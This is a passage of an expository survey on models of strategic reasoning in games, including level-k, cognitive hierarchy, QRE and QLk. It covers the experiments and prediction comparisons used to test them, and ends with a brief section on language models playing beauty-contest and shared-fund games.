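| Group I | Group II | Not significant |
| Group II | Group II | −0.85 |
| Group II | Group I | −1.92 |
| 60 students without labels | Anyone | Not significant |

The lesson had the largest effect on students who thought their opponents were better than themselves, as the model predicts. Students who thought their opponents were worse, or who knew nothing about them, hardly changed what they chose, so their earlier choices seem to have reflected beliefs about their opponents.

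A lesson that ends at 11 might also nudge people towards lower numbers even if they learn nothing. But such a nudge should have affected all five groups, and two did not respond.

### Opponents who pick at random

A more direct method is to tell people how their opponents behave. Agranov, Potamites and colleagues (2012), in *Beliefs and endogenous cognitive levels*, ran beauty contests with p = 2/3 in undergraduate classes, in groups of eight. Each student played against fellow students, seven economics graduate students trained in such games, or seven computers that picked numbers at random. The average guess was 35.1 against fellow students, 28.6 against graduate students and 34.3 against computers.

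Players don't need beliefs about how other people reason when they play against the computers. The best guess is about 32, allowing for the effect of one's own guess on the average, and anyone who can take at least one step of reasoning should guess near it. Only 49% of students guessed between 30 and 37. Wrong beliefs about other people can't explain the other guesses, but inattention might, since the exercise took less than ten minutes of a class and winners received $10.

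In another version, 54 students wrote down eight guesses at once, one for each possible mix of computers and graduate students. Agranov and colleagues sorted the students by how their guesses changed. For 43% of them, guesses fell as graduate students replaced computers, sometimes staying level but never rising. For another 44%, guesses rose and fell without a pattern. Most of the rest never changed their guess.

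| Graduate students among the seven opponents | 0 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average guess, students whose guesses only fell | 34.3 | 29.1 | 23.8 | 16.2 |
| Average guess, students without a pattern | 46.4 | 42.6 | 45.3 | 45.4 |

People in the first row look like level-1 players when they face computers and like level-2 or level-3 players when they face graduate students. They gave these answers on the same sheet, so a change in ability can't explain the difference. When Agranov and colleagues fitted the cognitive hierarchy model to all 54 students, τ rose from 0.81 with seven computers to 1.62 with seven graduate students. An estimate of τ therefore depends on both the people playing and the opponents they have in mind.

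People in the second row seem to be limited by something other than beliefs. Asen Ivanov, Dan Levin and Muriel Niederle found a similar limit in an auction experiment in which people bid against their own earlier bids. About 40% of people bid too much, and roughly 80% of those failed to respond well to their own earlier bids.

Georganas and colleagues had participants play against a random person and against the highest and lowest scorers on a quiz. Some participants adjusted to stronger opponents, but neither their quiz scores nor their estimated levels predicted who would.

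### Ring games

All the experiments so far count steps from an assumed level-0. Kneeland (2015), in *Identifying Higher‐Order Rationality*, avoided this assumption with games in which four players form a ring and each player's payoff depends only on their own choice and the next player's.

In a simplified example, Ann's payoff depends on Bob's choice, Bob's on Cara's, Cara's on Dan's, and Dan's on Ann's. Ann, Bob and Cara each earn 12 for matching the next player on X, 10 for matching on Y, and nothing otherwise. Games 1 and 2 differ only in Dan's payoffs. Whatever Ann does, Dan does better with X in game 1 and with Y in game 2.

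Each participant takes every seat in both games. From Cara's seat, a person who never thinks about Dan's payoffs sees the same game twice and should make the same choice both times. A person who expects Dan to pick his better option will choose X in game 1 and Y in game 2. To switch in the same way from Bob's seat, a person must also expect Cara to anticipate Dan's choice, and Ann's seat requires one more step of reasoning. The method assumes that people do not respond to payoffs beyond their reasoning, but it makes no assumption about what an unthinking player would do.

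| What the person's choices show | Share of Kneeland's subjects |
|---|---|
| Rational | 93% |
| Rational, and believes that others are rational | 71% |
| Also believes that others believe this | 44% |
| Holds at least one more order of this belief | 22% |

The shares are cumulative, so 22% of people stop at the first row, 27% at the second and 22% at the third. The 44% who reach at least the third row reason as far as a level-3 player. In Costa-Gomes and Crawford's guessing games, only 17 of 88 people (19%) followed level-3 or the equilibrium. Many people who stop after one or two steps in guessing games may therefore be able to go further, though the two experiments had different participants.

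Cerigioni, Germano and colleagues (2021) argue that the design of some games distorts the order of rationality that researchers infer from people's choices. A ring game, for example, might lead people through the chain of reasoning by showing them whose payoffs to look at next. They propose a new class, e-ring games, and compare the orders inferred for the same people in these and in the standard games.

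### Able to reason but unwilling to trust

Friedenberg, Kets and Kneeland (2016), in *Bounded Reasoning*, point out that a person may be able to reason about others and still not believe that those others are rational. Suppose that someone in Cara's seat in the example above picks Y in game 1 and X in game 2. The choices changed when only Dan's payoffs changed, so this person was thinking about Dan. But someone who expected Dan to pick his better option would have made the opposite choices. Kneeland's method would assign this person only the first order, although the person can reason further.

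Friedenberg and colleagues therefore separate a rationality bound, which counts the orders of belief in rationality, from a cognitive bound, which measures how far a person responds to others' payoffs in any way at all. They found a significant gap between the two in Kneeland's data. Careless players who choose at random would also produce some of these odd switches between games, so the size of the gap depends on how well the analysis separates reasoned choices from noise.

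*Does Level-k Behavior Imply Level-k Thinking?* gives more weight to ability. It compares ring games in which everyone moves at once with versions in which players move in turn. In the versions with turns, players need an extra step of reasoning to make the choice that fits their level, so anyone already at their limit should fail. More than half of the level-2 and level-3 players did fail, and scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test supported the division between those who failed and those who didn't.

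These results conflict less than they seem to, because they rest on different definitions of ability. A person who understands that Dan's payoffs matter but can't work out the next best response would count as unbounded by Friedenberg and colleagues' definition and bounded by the test with turns. The definitions also suit different purposes, and the ability to work out the next best response is the relevant one for predicting whether someone would reason further against a better opponent.

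### Test scores, memory and thinking time

If levels reflect ability, people with higher scores on reasoning tests should reach higher levels. In a 2016 study by David Gill and Victoria Prowse, students took a 60-question test of reasoning with visual patterns and then played a beauty contest for ten rounds. Groups with higher scores approached the equilibrium faster and had higher estimated levels. High scorers also took more steps of reasoning on average when their opponents had high scores, while low scorers did not adjust to their opponents.

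Alaoui and Penta note that test scores in this experiment affected how quickly people learned but not their first guesses. Terence Burnham and colleagues, by contrast, found that people with higher test scores chose lower numbers in a beauty contest. *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games* cites several more studies that link scores to levels, and Gill and Rosokha found the same link in their own repeated prisoner's dilemma. Georganas and colleagues found almost no link. Reasoning tests may also measure things other than the ability to think about other people's thinking, so Friedenberg and Kneeland (2023), in *Is Bounded Reasoning about Rationality Driven by Limited Ability?*, test for limited ability without them.

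Researchers can also make thinking harder. In an experiment at the University of California, San Diego, 111 people played 16 two-person guessing games while trying to remember three or seven letters. They earned nothing for a game if they recalled the letters wrongly. In 12 games they knew how many letters their opponent had to remember, and in the other four they knew only that three and seven were equally likely.

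When the opponent had seven letters, people's estimated levels were 0.77 lower on average if they also had seven letters than if they had three. But when the opponent had three letters, levels rose with the player's own load in 36% of comparisons and fell in 21%. People with three letters tended to choose lower levels against opponents with seven, as the cost–benefit model predicts, while people with seven letters tended to choose higher ones. The games may explain some of this, since each comparison pairs games with different ranges and multiples and estimates a level from a single guess.

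The same people then played against a computer that they knew would choose the equilibrium. When they had three letters to remember, 48% of their earlier guesses were at a lower level than their guess against the computer, and fewer than 20% were at a higher one. This supports the view that people often reason less deeply than they can.

*Cognitive sophistication and deliberation times* (Alós-Ferrer and Buckenmaier, 2021) extends Alaoui and Penta's model to predict how long people take to decide, and finds that people at higher levels think for longer. Gill and Prowse (2023) found the same. Agranov, Andrew Caplin and Chloe Tergiman recorded people's guesses over the three minutes after they learned the rules of a beauty contest. The average guess fell during that time, so some people look like low-level players only because they have not finished thinking.

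However, thinking time alone doesn't separate ability from belief. A person may think only briefly because the next step is too hard, or because she thinks it isn't worth taking against the opponents she expects. A quick thinker may also take three steps in the time someone else needs for one.

### When the role changes the reasoning

Friedman and Ward ran a version of Ochs's matching pennies in which row earned 80 for matching on U and L and 20 for matching on D and R, while column earned 20 for any mismatch. Using both choices and stated beliefs, they estimated that the player with the more unequal payoffs reasons more deeply, and that the role itself causes the difference. Neither fixed ability nor the stakes explains this result well. If depth were a fixed ability, students in both roles should have reasoned about equally deeply.

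The estimate comes from a modified cognitive hierarchy model in which players are also risk-averse. Both deeper reasoning and risk aversion can lead the row player to avoid U, so it would be hard to tell them apart from choices alone. Stated beliefs help because risk aversion changes what a player chooses but not what she expects her opponent to do.

Row has more at stake than column, but only in getting as far as U, the level-1 choice. By the measure of value used for Ann, a row player who leans towards D could gain up to 80 by thinking again, while one who leans towards U could gain at most 20, the same as a column player. On the cost–benefit explanation, then, row has a strong reason to reach U but no extra reason to think beyond it. Perhaps the large prize instead makes the next step easier, because a player who notices how attractive U is may wonder whether the opponent has noticed too.

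## Which model predicts play best, and do its parameters mean what they say?

Most of the estimates so far describe data the researchers already had. A model with more parameters fits such data better even if the extra parameters only capture chance patterns. Prediction is a harder test because the researcher estimates the parameters from one set of choices and scores the model on another, where the chance patterns are different.

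Models often rank differently on the data used to estimate them than on new data. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2017), in *Predicting human behavior in unrepeated, simultaneous-move games*, ranked models both ways and found that a model's rank was the same only 45% of the time. One model with eight parameters came fifth on the estimation data and fourteenth on new data. Yet few economists had tested predictions. Among the 1,805 works that cite the papers introducing the main models, Wright and Leyton-Brown found only three that compared the predictions of several of these models.

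### Five models and ten data sets

They therefore compared QRE, level-k, the cognitive hierarchy, noisy introspection and QLk on 13,863 choices from ten published studies. The studies covered 142 one-shot two-player games, 108 of which gave each player three options. Because λ depends on the units of payoff, they converted all payoffs to expected cents. They left out Costa-Gomes and Crawford's guessing games, which have so many options that the models' predictions are hard to compute, so the comparison lacks some of the clearest evidence for levels of reasoning.

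Wright and Leyton-Brown divided the games at random into ten parts, estimated each model on nine of them, and calculated the probability it gave to the choices in the tenth. They used each part once as the test, and repeated the whole procedure ten times with new divisions. All the choices from one game went into the same part, so each model was tested only on games that hadn't been used to estimate it, though the estimation data sometimes included the same people's choices in other games.

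Nash equilibrium had to be modified before it could be compared with the other models. In 82% of the games, every equilibrium gives zero probability to an option that someone chose, so a single such choice would rule it out. The researchers therefore added a probability that players choose at random, and the best estimate of that probability was well over one half.

Neither noise nor limited reasoning alone gave the best predictions overall. QRE and noisy introspection predicted better than level-k and the cognitive hierarchy in five data sets and worse in five others, including the pooled data. QLk, which combines noise with limited reasoning, predicted best on the pooled data. In most of the individual data sets no model predicted significantly better than QLk, but in four at least one did. One of those four came from a study by Goeree and Holt in which people played half of the games much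 as Nash equilibrium predicts.

On average, the pooled test choices were about 10⁹⁰ times more probable under the cognitive hierarchy than under random choice, and about 10¹⁰⁹ times more probable under QLk than under random choice. These factors are large because each is the product of small advantages over roughly 1,400 choices in each tenth of the data. The last column of the table converts them to a per-choice figure for a game with three options. The last two models are variants of QLk that Wright and Leyton-Brown built.

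| | Parameters | Power of ten | Probability given to a typical choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0 | 0 | 33.3% |
| Cognitive hierarchy | 1 | about 90 | 38.7% |
| QLk | 5 | 108.7 | 39.9% |
| Cognitive hierarchy with noise | 2 | 110.5 | 40.0% |
| Variant with the highest score | 7 | 113.5 | 40.2% |

With this much data, the difference between QLk and the cognitive hierarchy can't be due to chance, but it is only about one percentage point per choice.

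### A belief that doesn't match the facts

Stahl and Wilson's 1994 version of QLk has five parameters. Two set the shares of players at levels 0, 1 and 2. Two more set the precision of level-1 players and of level-2 players, and the fifth is the precision that level-2 players attribute to level-1 players. The model does not require this belief to match level-1 players' actual precision.

Wright and Leyton-Brown estimated the whole range of parameter values that the pooled data support. The table gives the medians, with payoffs in cents, and what they imply for a choice between two options whose expected payoffs differ by 10 cents.

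| | λ | Picks the better option |
|---|---|---|
| Level-1 players | 0.16 | 83% |
| Level-2 players | 0.56 | 99.6% |
| Level-1 players, as level-2 players imagine them | 0.05 | 62% |

If we take the parameter estimates literally, level-2 players choose very carefully but believe that level-1 players hardly respond to payoffs, when level-1 players are actually about three times as precise as level-2 players believe. The data strongly support this gap between belief and behavior. It could be real, since thinking two steps ahead is hard and people may make mistakes when they predict others.

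Wright and Leyton-Brown also considered that level-2 players might know that some of their opponents are level-0. QLk has no parameter for this, but attributing a low precision to level-1 players has nearly the same effect. The estimated shares are 32% for level-0, 42% for level-1 and 26% for level-2. A level-2 player who knew the level-0 and level-1 shares would expect an opponent to pick the better option 69% of the time, as a level-1 player with a λ of about 0.08 would. This explanation therefore accounts for most of the gap between 0.16 and 0.05, but not all.

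To test the idea, they built 29 versions of the model, which differed in the highest level, in whether all levels share one λ, in whether players know the true λ of the levels below, and in whether they expect only the next level down or a mixture of all lower levels. Among versions with up to six parameters, players in all the best predictors expect a mixture of lower levels and know the true λ of those levels. The simplest of these versions is a cognitive hierarchy with a Poisson distribution of levels and one λ for all levels, which Camerer, Nunnari and Palfrey had also applied to auctions. With two parameters, it predicted better than QLk did with five. The four versions with the highest scores allowed mistaken beliefs about λ, but they needed seven to ten parameters and their scores varied more between rounds of testing.

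The recommended values for the two-parameter model are λ = 0.20 and τ = 1.12. Without noisy responses, the estimate of τ was between 0.70 and 0.76, about half of the 1.5 that Camerer and colleagues suggested. Random level-0 players are then the only source of noise, so they have to account for every choice the model can't otherwise explain, and a τ of 0.73 puts 48% of people at level-0. Allowing noisy responses lowers that share to 33% and raises the average level.

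### Are a third of people really level-0?

Both models with noise put about a third of people at level-0, and for QLk the 95% interval is narrow, from 29% to 35%. Some researchers assume there are no level-0 players. Earlier estimates ranged from 0% in Stahl and Wilson's first study to 37% in one by Burchardi and Penczynski. Plain level-k gave 18%, but with an interval from 1% to 42%, because its errors are uniformly random, like level-0 play, so a player who errs looks just like a level-0 player.

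A high share could mean that many people don't think about their opponent, or that the models classify choices they can't explain as random. Wright and Leyton-Brown take the first possibility seriously because the share stayed high in models that account for noise separately. But a person who ignores the opponent need not choose at random, and might instead pick the action with the biggest number in the payoff table.

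In *Models of Level-0 Behavior for Predicting Human Behavior in Games* (2016), level-0 players favor options with certain attractive features. In the stag hunt where hare pays 5, stag offers the highest possible payoff, the highest joint payoff and the best result if both players choose the same option. Hare has the better worst case and the smaller possible regret, since a hunter who chose hare could have earned at most 4 more, and one who chose stag at most 5 more. If these features lead more than 5/9 of level-0 players to choose stag, players at level 1 and above should choose stag too. If level-0 players choose at random, all higher levels choose hare.

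Wright and Leyton-Brown report that richer level-0 models improved predictions significantly. *ElementaryNet* (2025) replaces the list of features with a neural network designed to represent only behavior that ignores the opponent's reasoning. These changes also affect who counts as level-0. Someone who always goes for the highest payoff looks like a noisy higher-level player if level-0 is random, but like an ordinary level-0 player under the richer model.

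### People who differ in λ

The models above usually assign everyone the same λ or the same level of reasoning. Rogers and colleagues' general model lets λ vary from person to person. In one version, players know the true distribution of λ in the population. In another, called truncated QRE, players ignore everyone whose λ is above a limit that rises with their own λ, but they know the relative proportions of people at each λ below it.

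Truncated QRE approaches the cognitive hierarchy model as the gaps between possible values of λ grow, provided the types follow a Poisson distribution. In truncated QRE, players recognize only values of λ below their own. If λ can be 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, a player with λ = 0 picks at random. A player with 0.1 thinks everyone else picks at random and responds noisily, like a level-1 player, and a player with 0.2 expects a mixture of those two types. If the gap is 100 instead of 0.1, everyone except the random players maximizes almost exactly, but they still think everyone else is a lower type. When the gaps are smaller, players who reason further are also more precise.

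Rogers and colleagues had 74 students at Caltech and UCLA play 17 matrix games once each, for 1,210 choices in all. Twelve of the games were rescaled versions of Stahl and Wilson's. The table shows how much more probable a typical choice was under each model than under random choice. The first column uses parameters estimated separately for each game, and the second uses the same parameters for all 17.

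| | Separate parameters | Same parameters |
|---|---|---|
| QRE | 17% | 12% |
| QRE with varying λ, correct beliefs | 18% | 13% |
| Cognitive hierarchy | 21% | 8% |
| Truncated QRE | 22% | 15% |
| Observed frequencies | 25% | – |

These results are fits rather than predictions, though the second column comes closer to what a forecaster needs. The cognitive hierarchy model drops from second place to last there because its τ varies so much between games, from 0 in some to almost 14 in another. Letting λ differ between people hardly improves the fit if the model assumes they know the true distribution of λ, but it helps more if the model assumes they underestimate others.

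One of the games shows why τ is so unstable. It is symmetric, and the table lists the row player's payoffs:

| | A | B | C | Students choosing the row | QRE | Cognitive hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | 59 | 51 | 17% | 11% | 33% |
| B | 91 | 27 | 51 | 20% | 25% | 33% |
| C | 51 | 43 | 53 | 63% | 64% | 33% |

Both players choosing C is a Nash equilibrium. A level-1 player chooses B, which has the highest average payoff, a level-2 player answers B with A, and a level-3 player answers A with B. This sequence never reaches C, so the cognitive hierarchy model fits best at τ = 0, where everyone chooses at random.

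QRE predicted poorly in a version of matching pennies that listed one option of each player twice. A logit rule treats the copies as separate options, so together they are chosen more often than the single option would be. QRE predicted that row players would choose the duplicated option 48% of the time, but they chose it 22% of the time. The cognitive hierarchy predicted 28%, since only its random players are more likely to choose an option because it is listed twice.

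Adding noise to the model raises the estimated number of reasoning steps, τ, as it did in Wright and Leyton-Brown's data. With the same parameters for all 17 games, τ was 0.53 in the cognitive hierarchy model and 1.57 in truncated QRE.

The same students also played 25 rounds of a betting game. Each player has partial information about which of four states has occurred. In equilibrium, the two never both agree to bet, because each can infer that the other would accept only a bet that favored them. The students often bet anyway, but they accepted only 5.5% of bets they knew they would lose, and 96.7% of bets they knew they would win. QRE predicted 12.9% and 78.7%, because a λ low enough to explain the other bets also implies many mistakes in these easy cases. Truncated QRE, in which some players are much more precise than others, predicted 4.8% and 95.2% and fitted the game best.

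### Noise that grows with each step

Evans and Prokopenko (2021), in *Bounded rationality for relaxing best response and mutual consistency*, combine noise and limited reasoning in another way. In their Quantal Hierarchy model, the player's own choice has precision β, and each further step of reasoning multiplies precision by a discount γ between 0 and 1. The next step therefore has precision βγ, the one after that βγ², and so on until payoffs make no difference and reasoning ends. With γ = 1, precision stays constant and the model becomes a form of AQRE. For the four-move centipede game, the estimates were β = 12.4 and γ = 0.22, which give precisions of 12.4, 2.7, 0.6 and 0.1 over four steps.

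They compared it with four other models in four kinds of game. For each data set, they repeatedly estimated the models on one half and tested them on the other. The table gives each model's average rank by prediction error, where 1 is best.

| | Data sets | Quantal Hierarchy | QRE | Cognitive hierarchy | Level-k | Nash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market entry | 5 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 3.8 | 5.0 | 3.2 |
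| Beauty contest | 6 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Centipede | 2 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Bargaining | 11 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 5.0 |

The new model ranks best overall, but this test is easier than Wright and Leyton-Brown's because each model predicted more choices in a game it had already been fitted to, rather than play in a new game. Level-k was also at a disadvantage because the version tested assumed that everyone had the same level and made exact best responses, whereas most researchers use a mixture of levels.

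The new model's advantage is largest in games where players move in turn. In one bargaining game, responders received 60 if they turned down an offer, yet some accepted less. The proposers' requests, however, were close to the best response. A single λ for both roles can't describe careful proposers and careless responders, but a low γ can.

The estimates are hard to interpret as descriptions of people, though. In the beauty contests, the Quantal Hierarchy parameters were 0.08 and 0.76 for students in the laboratory and 0.05 and 0.67 for game theorists, although game theorists guess much closer to the equilibrium. Evans and Prokopenko explain that the model has to fit a few very high guesses as well as the many low ones. For the cognitive hierarchy they estimated a τ between 5.4 and 5.8, which would put under 3% of people at levels 0 and 1, although 33 is one of the most popular guesses.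 In the market-entry game, the best level was usually 0, because any higher level predicts that everyone enters above some market size and nobody does below it. That estimate reflects the lack of noise in the model and is weak evidence about whether people think ahead.

### Letting the parameters change with the game

All these models keep the same parameters until the researcher estimates them again. Machine learning can help measure how much this assumption reduces predictive accuracy. In *Predicting and Understanding Initial Play* (2019), Drew Fudenberg and Annie Liang trained an algorithm on past experiments with matrix games and examined the games where it predicted well and the economic models did not. Based on these games, they added risk aversion to the level-1 model, which improved its predictions. On a new set of computer-generated games, a decision tree that chose which of two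 economic models to use for each game predicted even better.

In *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024) applied this approach to far more games. They generated 1,208 games with two options for each player and collected choices for both roles, which gives 2,416 decision problems. Online, 4,673 Americans each answered 20 of these problems without feedback, for 93,460 choices in total, or about 39 per problem. Payoffs ranged from 1 to 50 cents, and each person was paid for one randomly chosen game.

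They trained a neural network to predict, directly from the payoffs, what share of people choose each option. They scored every model by its completeness, which is 0% for random choice and 100% for the network. The last column of the table gives the typical error in the predicted share, in percentage points, for games held back for testing.

| | Completeness | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0% | 29.6 |
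| Nash equilibrium | 24% | 40.3 |
| QRE | 76.5% | 16.4 |
| Level-1 with noise | 77.5% | 16.0 |
| Level-1 with noise and risk aversion | 82% | 14.8 |
| Level-2 with noise, risk aversion and beliefs about others' noise | 86% | 13.5 |
| The same, with both kinds of noise varying by game | 96% | 10.4 |
| Levels vary by game as well | 97% | 9.8 |
| Neural network | 100% | 8.5 |

Nash equilibrium has a larger error than random choice because it usually predicts 0% or 100%. Its completeness measures only how well its predictions correlate with the data. The network can't be much improved because, with 39 choices per problem, chance alone moves the observed share by about 6.6 points, which accounts for more than half of the network's squared error.

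The assumed depth of reasoning made almost no difference. With risk aversion and a separate belief about others' noise, level-2 scored 86%, level-3 86.5% and QRE 86%. In games with two options for each player, we therefore can't tell from average choices whether people reason two steps, three steps or all the way to an equilibrium with noise. Letting noise vary from game to game did matter. The level-2 model reached 94% when only a player's own noise varied, but fell to 74%, below the model with fixed parameters, when only beliefs about the opponent's noise varied.

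Zhu and colleagues interpret the variation as a response to complexity. They related the λ that a network had learned for each game to the game's features, then combined those features into a complexity index. People were less noisy in games with an equilibrium that gave both players their highest payoff. They were noisier when the equilibrium took more steps of reasoning to reach, when payoffs varied more, and when each option was better against one of the opponent's choices and worse against the other. In a second experiment with 500 new games and 1,008 people, players took longer and felt less certain of their choices in games that scored higher on the index. The correlations were modest, at 0.23 and 0.24.

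The index explains a third of the variation in the estimated λ, and payoff size may account for part of that. People's choices were noisier when their highest possible payoff was larger, although the researchers had expected such games to be easier. Larger payoffs also raise the variance. In McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber's experiment, quadrupling the payoffs lowered λ without making the game more complicated, so a higher score on this index doesn't always mean a game is harder to think about.

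### Language models as players

Researchers have begun to fit the same models to language models, partly to see whether these could replace people in experiments. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) had six sizes of one small open model, Qwen 2.5, play a beauty contest with p = 2/3 and a ten-round game about contributing to a shared fund. People's guesses are spread over several levels, but each language model kept to one or two numbers. The largest guessed 44.4 almost every time, which is two steps of reasoning from 100 but not a whole number of steps from 50. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, widened the spread around these numbers without adding the other levels. In the shared-fund game, people's contributions fell by about 0.9 tokens per round, while the models' rose slightly on average. In a beauty contest experiment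 that Teo describes, more capable models differed from people in the opposite direction, guessing around 18 compared with 37 for people.
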